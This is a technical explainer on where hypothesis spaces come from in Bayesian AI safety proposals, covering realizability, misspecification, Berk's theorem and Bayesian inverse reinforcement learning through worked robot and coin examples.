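# Where hypothesis spaces come from in Bayesian approaches to AI safety

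## Hypothesis spaces, priors and the assumption that the truth is included

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty in which a person or machine assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. It is a standard tool of statistics and, in philosophy, a leading account of rational belief. Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that use it, with hypotheses about what a person wants, what is true of the world, or whether an action would do harm. The set of hypotheses to which such a system can assign probability is its *hypothesis space*. A person or process has to supply that space before the first observation, and many of the proven guarantees hold only if it includes the true hypothesis.

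Keeping several interpretations open is attractive for safety because a system can then be careful where they disagree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and pursue no goals. In its example, two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one implies that an action is harmful. Under ordinary training objectives, a neural network scores just as well by putting all its belief in one explanation, which may be the harmless one. A Bayesian system averages over both. If one explanation puts the chance of harm at 90% and the other at zero, and they have equal weight, the average is 45%, which should be enough to stop the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter rule, which uses the highest estimate of harm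 from any theory compatible with the data. This guarantees that the correct theory's estimate is no higher than the one used, even if nobody knows which theory is correct, but only if the correct theory is among those considered.

### Bayes' rule and the zero that never moves

Suppose a household robot carries dishes and its owner keeps reaching out to slow it down. The designer allowed for the owner wanting either speed or care with fragile objects. But the owner wants quiet, because a baby is asleep next door. The designer never thought of that, so quiet has probability zero in the robot's prior.

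The probability of a hypothesis before the data are seen is its *prior*. The probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data is its *likelihood*, and its probability after updating on the data is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence, so P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the likelihood and P(h | e) is the posterior. P(e) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis in the space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

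| What the owner wants | Prior | Likelihood of a slowdown | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after one slowdown | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Care | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posterior from the first slowdown becomes the prior for the second. Quiet predicted the evidence better than either rival, but its probability stays at zero however many slowdowns follow, because zero times any number is zero. The probability of care keeps rising toward certainty and reaches 98% after a third slowdown. The robot applies the rule correctly and becomes steadily more confident of a wrong answer. Leaving a hypothesis off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

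Philosophers use "the likelihood *of the hypothesis*" to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, a usage that Easwaran (2011) calls confusing in *Bayesianism II*. Likelihoods don't have to add up to one, and those in the table add up to 1.6.

### Realizability and misspecification

*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the true hypothesis and, if the space is countable, that the prior gives this hypothesis a probability above zero. (A space is countable if its members can be numbered one, two, three and so on.) The second condition applies only to countable spaces because in a continuous space, such as all possible biases of a coin, a single point usually has probability zero even when it is the truth. *Misspecification* is the failure of realizability, when no hypothesis in the space is true.

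Game theorists call realizability a *grain of truth*. In *Embedded World-Models*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that this assumption is harder to satisfy in games. In ordinary machine learning, assuming realizability may be unrealistic, but it usually doesn't lead to a contradiction. In a game, each player's hypotheses have to include the other player, who is also reasoning about them. If two people play rock-paper-scissors to win and each can predict the other better than chance, the result is something like the liar paradox.

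Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution and a countable set of distinct theories about that distribution. If the set includes the true theory, an assumption called realizability, and the theory's prior probability is above zero, its posterior converges to one as observations accumulate. This holds even if the prior is one in a billion. Without realizability, the posterior may settle on the least bad hypothesis available or never settle.

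For a hypothesis to count as true, its likelihoods must be right as well as its claim about what the owner wants. The robot's likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.6 came from the designer's assumption that a person who wants speed will rarely slow the robot down and that a person who wants care often will. An assumed link between what people want and what they do is called a *behaviour model*. If the link is wrong, the robot is misspecified even if the owner's real wish is on its list. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the inference of a person's *reward function* from their behaviour. A reward function scores states or actions, and here it represents what the person wants. Skalse and Abate hold that no realistic behaviour model will ever be entirely free of misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

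Current methods still need both a prior and a model of how people choose. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a prior over reward functions with the standard assumption of "Boltzmann rationality", which is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The method then uses the posterior to find policies that guard against bad outcomes and to choose the starting point for the next demonstration it requests.

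### Why a learner cannot start with every possibility on an equal footing

The *no-free-lunch* theorems, a family of results that goes back to the 1990s, show why including every hypothesis and favouring none does not solve this problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes.

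Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. A learner that began with equal probability on every possible rule can only eliminate the rules that conflict with the three observations. About 288 quintillion rules remain, divided equally among the nineteen possible answers, so the probability that 0 goes to 0 is still one in nineteen. The learner has eliminated an enormous number of rules but learned nothing about the cases it has not seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a learner of this kind that has seen a thousand years of blue skies and still considers green just as likely as blue tomorrow.

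Past experience cannot supply the missing preference either. Using earlier problems to learn which kinds of rule are common is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it. They also apply the argument to a toy model of evolution, in which each creature carries one fixed rule and survives the day only if its rule gives the right answer. After three days, every survivor handles 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On day four, the survivors do no better than chance unless the original population was already skewed towards rules such as "leave the number alone".

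These theorems don't support the popular conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Their example is a bowl of oatmeal that is tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two on another three, and three on the last. The methods tie only if all eight histories count equally, which assumes a world in which nobody can learn. The theorems still support the weaker claim that no method using only data succeeds wherever some other method would. Bayesian inference uses a prior as well as data, and its output is undefined until someone supplies that prior.

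Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as healthy. The user states the assumptions for the task, and theory is used to assess how well the method does relative to them. Ebtekar and colleagues consider handcrafted assumptions increasingly hard to defend as people apply AI models to arbitrary tasks, and they look for a bias general enough to cover all of those tasks. A guarantee relative to the user's assumptions seems good enough for a spam filter, but it is less reassuring for a system meant to stop catastrophes, where the dangerous cases may well be the ones its designers did not model. On either view the hypothesis space is an input, so it makes sense to ask who chose the hypothesis space in any proposal.

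### Where hypothesis spaces come from

In robotics, an engineer often picks a few features of the task, such as speed or distance from the owner, and each way of weighting them is a hypothesis. A statistician may pick a *parametric family*, which is a formula with adjustable numbers. In logistic regression, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald use as their standard case, every setting of the coefficients is a hypothesis about how likely each label is. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that Ebtekar and colleagues build on, treats all computer programs as hypotheses and gives shorter ones more weight. The space can also consist of sentences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics or code. The space can also be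 whatever a trained network can represent. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes an ensemble of reward models that predict whether a partial chain of reasoning will reach a correct answer, and each model is one hypothesis.

These spaces differ in how easily anyone can check them for gaps. An engineer can read a list of six features and notice that noise is missing, but nobody can see what an ensemble of neural networks leaves out by inspecting it. When the hypotheses are programs or sentences, choosing the space is largely a matter of choosing the language they are written in. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this choice an important question and left it unsettled.

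### Five failures that are easy to confuse

A Bayesian system might give a bad answer because its hypothesis space leaves out the truth. Four other failures can look the same to an outside observer but need different fixes.

| Failure | Example with the robot | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is missing | The owner wants quiet, and the space contains only speed and care | A new hypothesis |
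| The truth is indistinguishable from a rival | The owner worries about fragile things, or only about glass, and everything fragile in the house is glass | A different kind of observation |
| The prior on the truth is very low | Quiet is in the space, at one in a million | Much more data, or a better prior |
| The data are too few | One slowdown leaves speed at 0.4 and care at 0.6 | More data |
| The posterior is badly approximated | Bayes' rule gives care 0.6, and the robot's neural network outputs 0.95 | More computation or better training |

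In robotics, a hypothesis space that omits the truth is a practical problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because cups should stay close to the table, while the robot's hypotheses about what people care about do not include distance to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over objectives does not protect against this problem, because the robot treats the push as evidence about which of its hypotheses is correct and assigns no probability to all of them being wrong.

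*Non-identifiability* occurs when two or more hypotheses predict the same data, so that no amount of such data can separate them. Skalse and Abate give the basic example from reward inference, where two different reward functions can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. This can happen even when realizability holds, and it is dangerous because hypotheses that agree about the past can disagree about the next action. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues gave an example in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and its rival predicts when harm is *recorded* as having occurred. While the recording works, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recording fails, the observations come from the faulty record, so the evidence tends to favour the second, wrong theory.

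A very low prior on the true hypothesis delays learning. If quiet has a prior of one in a million and care has a prior of 0.2, and each slowdown multiplies the odds of quiet against care by 1.5, it takes 31 slowdowns in a row for quiet to become more probable than care, and the owner may have lost patience by then. The low prior also weakens formal guarantees. For observations that need not be independent, the 2024 paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the truth never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of one in a million and δ at one in a hundred, that lower bound is one in a hundred million. To be confident of including the true theory, a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an action whose estimated probability of harm is too high, would then have to take into account theories with almost no posterior weight.

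Shortage of data is the mildest of the five. A robot that has seen one slowdown and assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to its two hypotheses has made no mistake. If it acts cautiously while those probabilities are close, it is behaving as its designers hoped.

Exact updating requires summing over every hypothesis, which is infeasible for a large space, so designers train a network to estimate the result, and the estimate can be poor. One symptom of a poor estimate is incoherence. The probability of a claim should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests current language models on this identity, and cites earlier work in which models violated simpler ones, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. In the design that Bengio and colleagues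 set out in 2026, more computing power should bring the network's answers closer to the true posterior. They add that the posterior can itself be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and more computing power does not fix any of these.

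## What Bayesian updating does when the truth is missing

If the truth is missing from the hypothesis space, the probability it should have had goes to the hypotheses that are present. In the household robot's case, most of it went to the care hypothesis. A theorem from 1966 shows why this happens and which wrong hypotheses a Bayesian learner will favour in the long run.

### Why the posterior gathers on the closest hypothesis

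Take two hypotheses, A and B, and a series of independent observations. Each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of their likelihoods. The term P(e) in Bayes' rule is the same for both, so it cancels. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after n observations = log of the prior odds + sum over the observations of log( P(x | A) / P(x | B) )

If all the observations come from one fixed distribution, the average of the terms in that sum settles down as n grows. What it settles on is a difference between two KL divergences. The *KL divergence* of a hypothesis, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average log-likelihood, per observation, that the hypothesis loses against the true distribution:

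D(truth ‖ h) = sum over outcomes x of P(x | truth) × log( P(x | truth) / P(x | h) )

It is zero if h gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the odds of A against B after n observations are roughly:

prior odds × exp( n × [ D(truth ‖ B) − D(truth ‖ A) ] )

The exponent grows in proportion to n, so the posterior odds eventually favor the closer hypothesis, even if it is only slightly closer. The prior odds are a fixed factor, and enough data will outweigh them unless one of the priors is zero.

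Suppose the robot's owner, who wants quiet, slows it down nine times out of ten. The care hypothesis predicted six times out of ten, a KL divergence of 0.23 from the actual rate, and the speed hypothesis predicted one in ten, a divergence of 1.76. The odds of care against speed therefore grow by a factor of about 4.6 per occasion. Updating favors care because it is less wrong about how often the owner intervenes, which has little to do with whether it resembles what the owner wants.

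Berk proved a general version in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), showing that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set called the "asymptotic carrier". *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, states that for a finite space and independent data, the posterior probability of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, among those the prior allows, goes to one. Convergence to the truth under realizability is the special case where the smallest divergence is zero. Bengio and colleagues use the same idea in their 2024 paper on guardrails. When the true theory is missing, their convergence result still holds for the closest theories, but there is then no guarantee that those theories' estimates of harm reflect the real risk.

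### Three coins

In the first example, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, 40% heads and 70% heads, and starts with equal probability on each. A head multiplies the odds of the 40% hypothesis against the 70% hypothesis by 4/7, and a tail multiplies them by 2, so one of each multiplies them by 8/7. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are 8/7 to the power of 50, or about 800 to 1. After 200 flips split evenly, they are about 630,000 to 1.

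The KL divergences are 0.020 for the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.087 for the 0.7 hypothesis, and multiplying the difference by 100 gives the same answer. About one run of 100 flips in seven has 56 or more heads, which is enough to put 0.7 ahead by chance. By 1,000 flips, fewer than one run in a thousand favours 0.7. The learner will then be almost certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, even though about half the flips have been heads.

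In the second example, 0.6 replaces 0.7, so the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The odds of 0.6 against 0.4 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, each flip is equally likely to raise or lower that difference by one, so the difference follows a random walk. Its typical size grows as the square root of the number of flips, reaching about 10 after 100 flips and 100 after 10,000. A lead of 10 heads gives odds of 58 to 1, and a lead of 100 gives odds of about 400 quadrillion to 1.

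So the learner becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and which one depends on chance. The posterior puts more than 99% on one of the two hypotheses in about 27% of runs after 100 flips, and in about 91% after 10,000. A random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero, though the waits get longer, so the learner may later become just as certain of the other hypothesis. Updating on the data made the prediction worse, because before the first flip, averaging the two hypotheses gave heads the correct probability of 0.5.

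Berk had already given an example in which the posterior never converges. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, uses a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 45% or 55% of the time, and calls the result "Berk's paradox". Giordano thinks the example is not entirely contrived, since choosing which variables to include in a regression can cause the same problem. A worse hypothesis can also keep up with a better one for a while when the two aren't tied. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, take hypotheses of 20% and 80% for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so 80% is closer. After 50 flips, the worse hypothesis is still level or ahead about one time in ten. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, this would almost never happen.

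In the third example, the learner's space contains every possible bias, all equally likely at first. Laplace's rule then gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). But the coin follows a pattern of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

| Block just ended | Heads and tails so far | Probability of heads on the next flip | Next block |
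|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 and 2 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 and 10 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 and 10 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 and 42 | 0.34 | 64 heads |
| 64 heads | 85 and 42 | 0.67 | 128 tails |

At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that never appears in the next block. After the 64 heads, it still considers heads more likely than tails for each of the next 43 flips, all of which are tails. Someone who always guessed that the next flip would match the last would be wrong only six times on flips 2 through 127.

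Berk's theorem doesn't apply here because the flips don't come from one fixed distribution. The share of heads keeps swinging between a third and two-thirds, and the closest bias swings with it. The hypothesis space contained every bias, but each hypothesis also included the false claim that the flips are independent.

### Why the posterior narrows anyway

A learner in this position can become confident instead of remaining unsure. After the 64 heads, the third learner puts 95% of its posterior on biases between about 0.58 and 0.75. After the 128 tails that follow, the range is about 0.28 to 0.39, which is narrower than the first range and does not overlap it.

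This learner's posterior depends only on how many heads and tails it has seen, so an ordinary coin that gave 85 heads and 42 tails in a jumbled order would have produced the same posterior as the blocks did. More generally, Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. If every hypothesis makes an observation a thousand times less likely than it should be, that factor cancels when the rule divides by P(e).

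*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a learner who considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its probability of heads is 0.8 or that it is 0.2, when the coin actually has two heads. After 50 heads in a row, the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are 4⁵⁰ to 1, which is more than 10³⁰ to 1. Yet a coin with a 0.8 probability of heads would produce such a run only about once in 70,000 tries. With each further head, the learner becomes more confident that a fifth of future flips will be tails, even though the evidence against both hypotheses is growing.

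Most statisticians meet the same problem in smooth models with a few adjustable numbers. If such a model is correct, the posterior comes to resemble a bell curve around the true value, and its width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. This result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, is why a 95% *credible interval*, a range containing 95% of the posterior, also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets.

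*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that a wrong model also gives a bell curve that narrows at this rate. The curve gathers around the value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but its width is generally not a correct error bar even for that value.

In their simplest example, the model treats each measurement as normally distributed with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, while the true standard deviation is something else. The closest hypothesis has the correct mean, so the posterior is centred correctly. With 100 measurements and a flat prior, the 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of its centre, whatever the true spread is. If the true standard deviation is 3, the interval should be three times as wide, and it contains the true mean in only about 49% of datasets. If the true standard deviation is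 0.5, the interval is too wide and contains the true mean in more than 99.9% of datasets. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports that intervals can also be too narrow or too wide in models with several layers of unknowns.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, had worked out the corresponding problem for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameter value that makes the data most probable. That estimate also converges to the value with the smallest KL divergence, and White showed that the standard tests built around it are invalid if the model is wrong. The correction uses two quantities. V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls away from its peak. J measures how much the individual observations disagree about where the peak is. The variance of the estimate is then:

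V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the "sandwich" formula because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has variance V⁻¹ / n, which leaves J out. In a correct model J equals V, so the sandwich formula reduces to the same variance. In the example with the wrong spread, V is 1 and J is the true variance, which is 9 if the true standard deviation is 3.

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, recommends replacing the posterior with an artificial normal distribution with the sandwich variance. In large samples, this generally lowers losses in decisions about the closest value. It gives a better error bar for that value, but the value may still not be the quantity we want to know. White warned that the estimate has a well-defined limit but "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of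 interest".

### Why the closest hypothesis may not be the best one to act on

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, using a logarithmic score averaged over everything that happens, but a decision usually depends on its predictions of a narrower set of events.

The first coin illustrates this. Suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if the next flip is heads. The coin is fair, so buying the ticket makes five cents on average. A learner convinced of 0.4, the closer hypothesis, values the ticket at 40 cents and refuses it. A learner convinced of 0.7 buys it and does better. If the ticket costs 55 cents, only the closer hypothesis gives the right decision.

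The logarithm also makes some errors count far more than they would in a decision. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the only hypotheses are that it always lands heads and that it is fair. The first tail permanently rules out "always heads", which gave tails a probability of zero, and the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair. Yet "always heads" is much better for guessing the next flip, since it would be right 99% of the time.

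Averaging can also hide errors. A hypothesis that is badly wrong about a situation that comes up once in ten thousand observations is penalized only slightly, even when that situation is the one where harm occurs, as it is for a guardrail.

Economists often make decisions with models they know to be wrong. They use the term *pseudo-true value* for the value that such a model's estimates converge to. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian would want to act on that value. They use a measure of fit related to, but different from, KL divergence, and assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model being wrong.

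One of their examples concerns a policymaker who wants to set a subsidy equal to the average effect of a treatment across the population. A researcher uses a model in which the treatment affects everyone equally, and estimates the effect from a random factor that nudges some people into taking it. If the effect varies from person to person, the estimate may converge to the average among people who respond to the nudge. That average is meaningful, but the policymaker needs the average across the whole population to set the subsidy.

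Andrews and colleagues find that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value only under special priors. These priors treat misspecification as negligible and lead the Bayesian to keep believing it is as small as possible, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. The result no longer holds after seemingly small changes to the prior. Andrews and colleagues instead propose intervals centred on the pseudo-true value that, unlike an ordinary posterior, widen as the model's best fit gets worse.

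In linear regression, the hypothesis closest to the truth also has the smallest squared error of any in the space, so a user who cares about squared error would want the posterior to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the posterior may fail to do so. In their simplest simulation, half the data points have inputs spread between −1 and 1 and outputs that are noise around zero. The other half have both input and output exactly zero. The right formula predicts zero everywhere, and the space includes it with a substantial prior. The model is wrong only in assuming that the noise is the same for every input.

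Even so, the posterior moved towards complicated formulas with up to 50 terms. In one set of runs, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until around 100 observations. Averaging over hypotheses caused this. A blend of many bad formulas predicted the noiseless points very confidently and gained more log-likelihood there than it lost elsewhere, so it beat every individual hypothesis on the logarithmic score while predicting the output poorly.

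The paper concludes that the informal version of Berk's theorem, in which updating with a wrong model leads to the closest hypothesis, needs stronger conditions than people tend to assume. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version for very large hypothesis spaces, with conditions on the size of the space and how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen reduce the damage in their own example with a *tempered* posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

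Berk's theorem guarantees less when a learner chooses actions based on its beliefs, because those actions affect the data it sees. A robot that believes its owner wants care will move slowly, so most of its data will be about how the owner treats a slow robot. Which hypothesis is closest to the truth can then depend on how often the robot takes each action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that Berk's result applies directly if the actions come from a fixed distribution. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that are close to the best for the mix of actions taken so far. Even if one hypothesis is always the closest, the posterior need not settle on it, since the gap between it and a rival may shrink as the mix changes.

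### When a wrong model does no harm

Nearly every model in use is misspecified, and many work well. A misspecified model is harmless if it gives good predictions of the quantities that the decision depends on, in the situations where it will be used.

If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a learner using Laplace's rule will converge to a probability of one half for heads. That estimate is useless for guessing the next flip, which anyone who noticed the pattern could predict perfectly, but it gives the right number of heads to expect in the next thousand flips, 500. Similarly, the model with the wrong standard deviation does no harm to a user who wants the mean and has plenty of data, but it misleads one who relies on the error bar.

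A model that has predicted well so far can still predict badly in new situations. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a researcher who fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to outcomes at several observed inputs and then uses it at two unobserved ones. If the true relationship has another shape, the best-fitting curve can match the observed points closely and still be far off at the new inputs. The researcher cannot tell from the data how far off it is without a further assumption about how the model might be wrong.

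This condition is hard to satisfy for an AI system meant to act in the world, because its users would have to know which situations it will face and have grounds for trusting its predictions there. A long record of accurate predictions helps if the future resembles the past, but much less if the system is about to take a kind of action it has never taken before.

### When the truth is present but the space is too large

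Adding more hypotheses to fix this can create a different problem. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that a posterior can converge to a wrong answer even though the prior does not exclude the truth. This cannot happen when there are finitely many outcomes, as with a coin or an ordinary die, but it can when there are infinitely many. In an example that Freedman published in 1963, the true distribution on the whole numbers is geometric with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. As data accumulate, the posterior nevertheless concentrates on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. An older theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees convergence to the truth except on a set of cases to which the prior gives probability zero, but this reassures only people who already trust the prior. Freedman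 designed the 1963 prior to fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use it. They therefore add examples with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one, the aim is to estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution, and the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the true centre, although the ordinary average would have found it. The convergence theorem of Bengio and colleagues avoids this failure because it assumes a countable hypothesis space.

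## Candidate reward functions: which goals a system can consider

When a system learns what a person wants, its hypotheses are reward functions. Many of these systems use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

### From behaviour to a posterior over goals

Earlier algorithms looked for a single reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Because several usually fit, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on reward functions instead and update it on the expert's actions, using this likelihood:

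P(action a in state s | reward function R) ∝ exp( β × Q(s, a, R) )

Q(s, a, R) is the total reward, under R, that the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The *inverse temperature* β (α in the paper) measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. If β is 5, an action worth one point more than another is about 148 times as probable.

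Ramachandran and Amir chose a broad hypothesis space that contains every way of assigning rewards, up to some maximum size, to a finite list of states. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier algorithm. But the list of states still limits the space. If a robot's states include where its arm is but not whether a baby is asleep next door, no reward function over those states can make the reward depend on whether the baby is asleep.

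They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function in the posterior. A robot following this rule takes no extra care when its candidate goals conflict, unless the conflict changes the average. Any further caution requires a different decision rule.

A robot arm has far too many possible positions for a separate reward at each, so engineers make the reward a weighted sum of the few features they have picked:

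reward(path) = w₁ × path length + w₂ × distance to the person + …

The engineer's choice of features determines the hypothesis space, and leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero in every hypothesis.

### Learning how far to trust the candidate goals

Bobu and colleagues, whose example was a robot with no feature for distance to the table, respond by treating β as unknown. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot keeps a joint belief over β and the weights. A high β fits when one of the robot's goals explains the person's input well, and a low β fits better when the input looks like a poor choice under every goal. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every probability unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues compare only weight vectors of length one.

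Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup along path A, B or C. Goal 1 rewards short paths and gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0. Goal 2 rewards staying clear of a laptop and gives them scores of 0, 1 and 0.5. The person picks C because they want the cup kept low over the table, which neither goal includes.

With β fixed at 5 and the two goals equally likely at first, goal 2 gets 92% of the posterior. It gave the person's choice a probability of less than 8%, but goal 1 gave it less than 1%. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 5, there are four hypotheses:

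| Goal | β | Prior | Probability of picking C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0754 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3333 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3333 | 0.445 |

The system now gives a 89% probability to β = 0, which means that neither goal explains the choice, and the probability of goal 2 falls to 55%. If the person picks C again, the system with a fixed β gives goal 2 a 99% probability, while the one learning β lowers it to 51%.

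The second system returns to its prior, which was 50% on each of two wrong goals. It has learned nothing false, but it still hasn't learned anything about the table. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the correction and continue its original task. If it ignores the correction, any danger in the original plan remains.

### Tests with demonstrations and physical corrections

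In the first test, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, down to a table. The researchers gave the robot three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. They paired each of 19 sets of weights on these features with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When participants were asked to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct goal. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the features, the posterior spread almost evenly over the goals and favoured the lowest values of β.

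Two other cases went less well. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal from them. It was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations, because the other demonstrations ignored the laptop. In the second case, the robot did have the right feature, distance to the table. But its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, while most people lowered it gradually, so the goal was unclear from a single demonstration. All 12 together indicated the correct goal.

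Physical corrections are harder because the robot has to update while it is moving, and the full joint calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient a push is:

estimated β = k / ( 2λ × ( size of push² − size of smallest sufficient push² ) )

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. The "smallest sufficient push" is the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down is close to that minimum, so the estimate is high. Someone trying to straighten a tilted cup may also change its height, but with a harder push than that change required, so the estimate is low. The robot then scales its update by the probability that the push was meant to change a feature it knows. The researchers calibrated that probability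 using recorded pushes from 12 more people whose intentions they knew.

The user study had 12 participants, 10 of them with technical backgrounds. In two tasks the robot arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the desired path, then corrected the robot under both learning methods.

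| Measure | Feature in the space | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between actual and desired path | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller when the robot estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How much the weights moved around | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense, since the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

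Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich hypothesis space can explain a few inputs by accident. Suppose we add a third wrong goal to the three-path example. It scores C at 1 and the others at 0 because C happens to pass farthest from a window. With equal priors on the three goals, the probability of β = 0 after one choice is 48% instead of 89%, and the probability of the window goal is 64%. The warning is much weaker, even though the person's real goal is still missing. Only more varied choices could show that the window goal is wrong. A low β is also ambiguous, because a wrong behaviour model can cause it.

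### The options a person could have chosen

The probability of a choice depends on what else was available, so the robot also needs a *choice set*, the options it assumes the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

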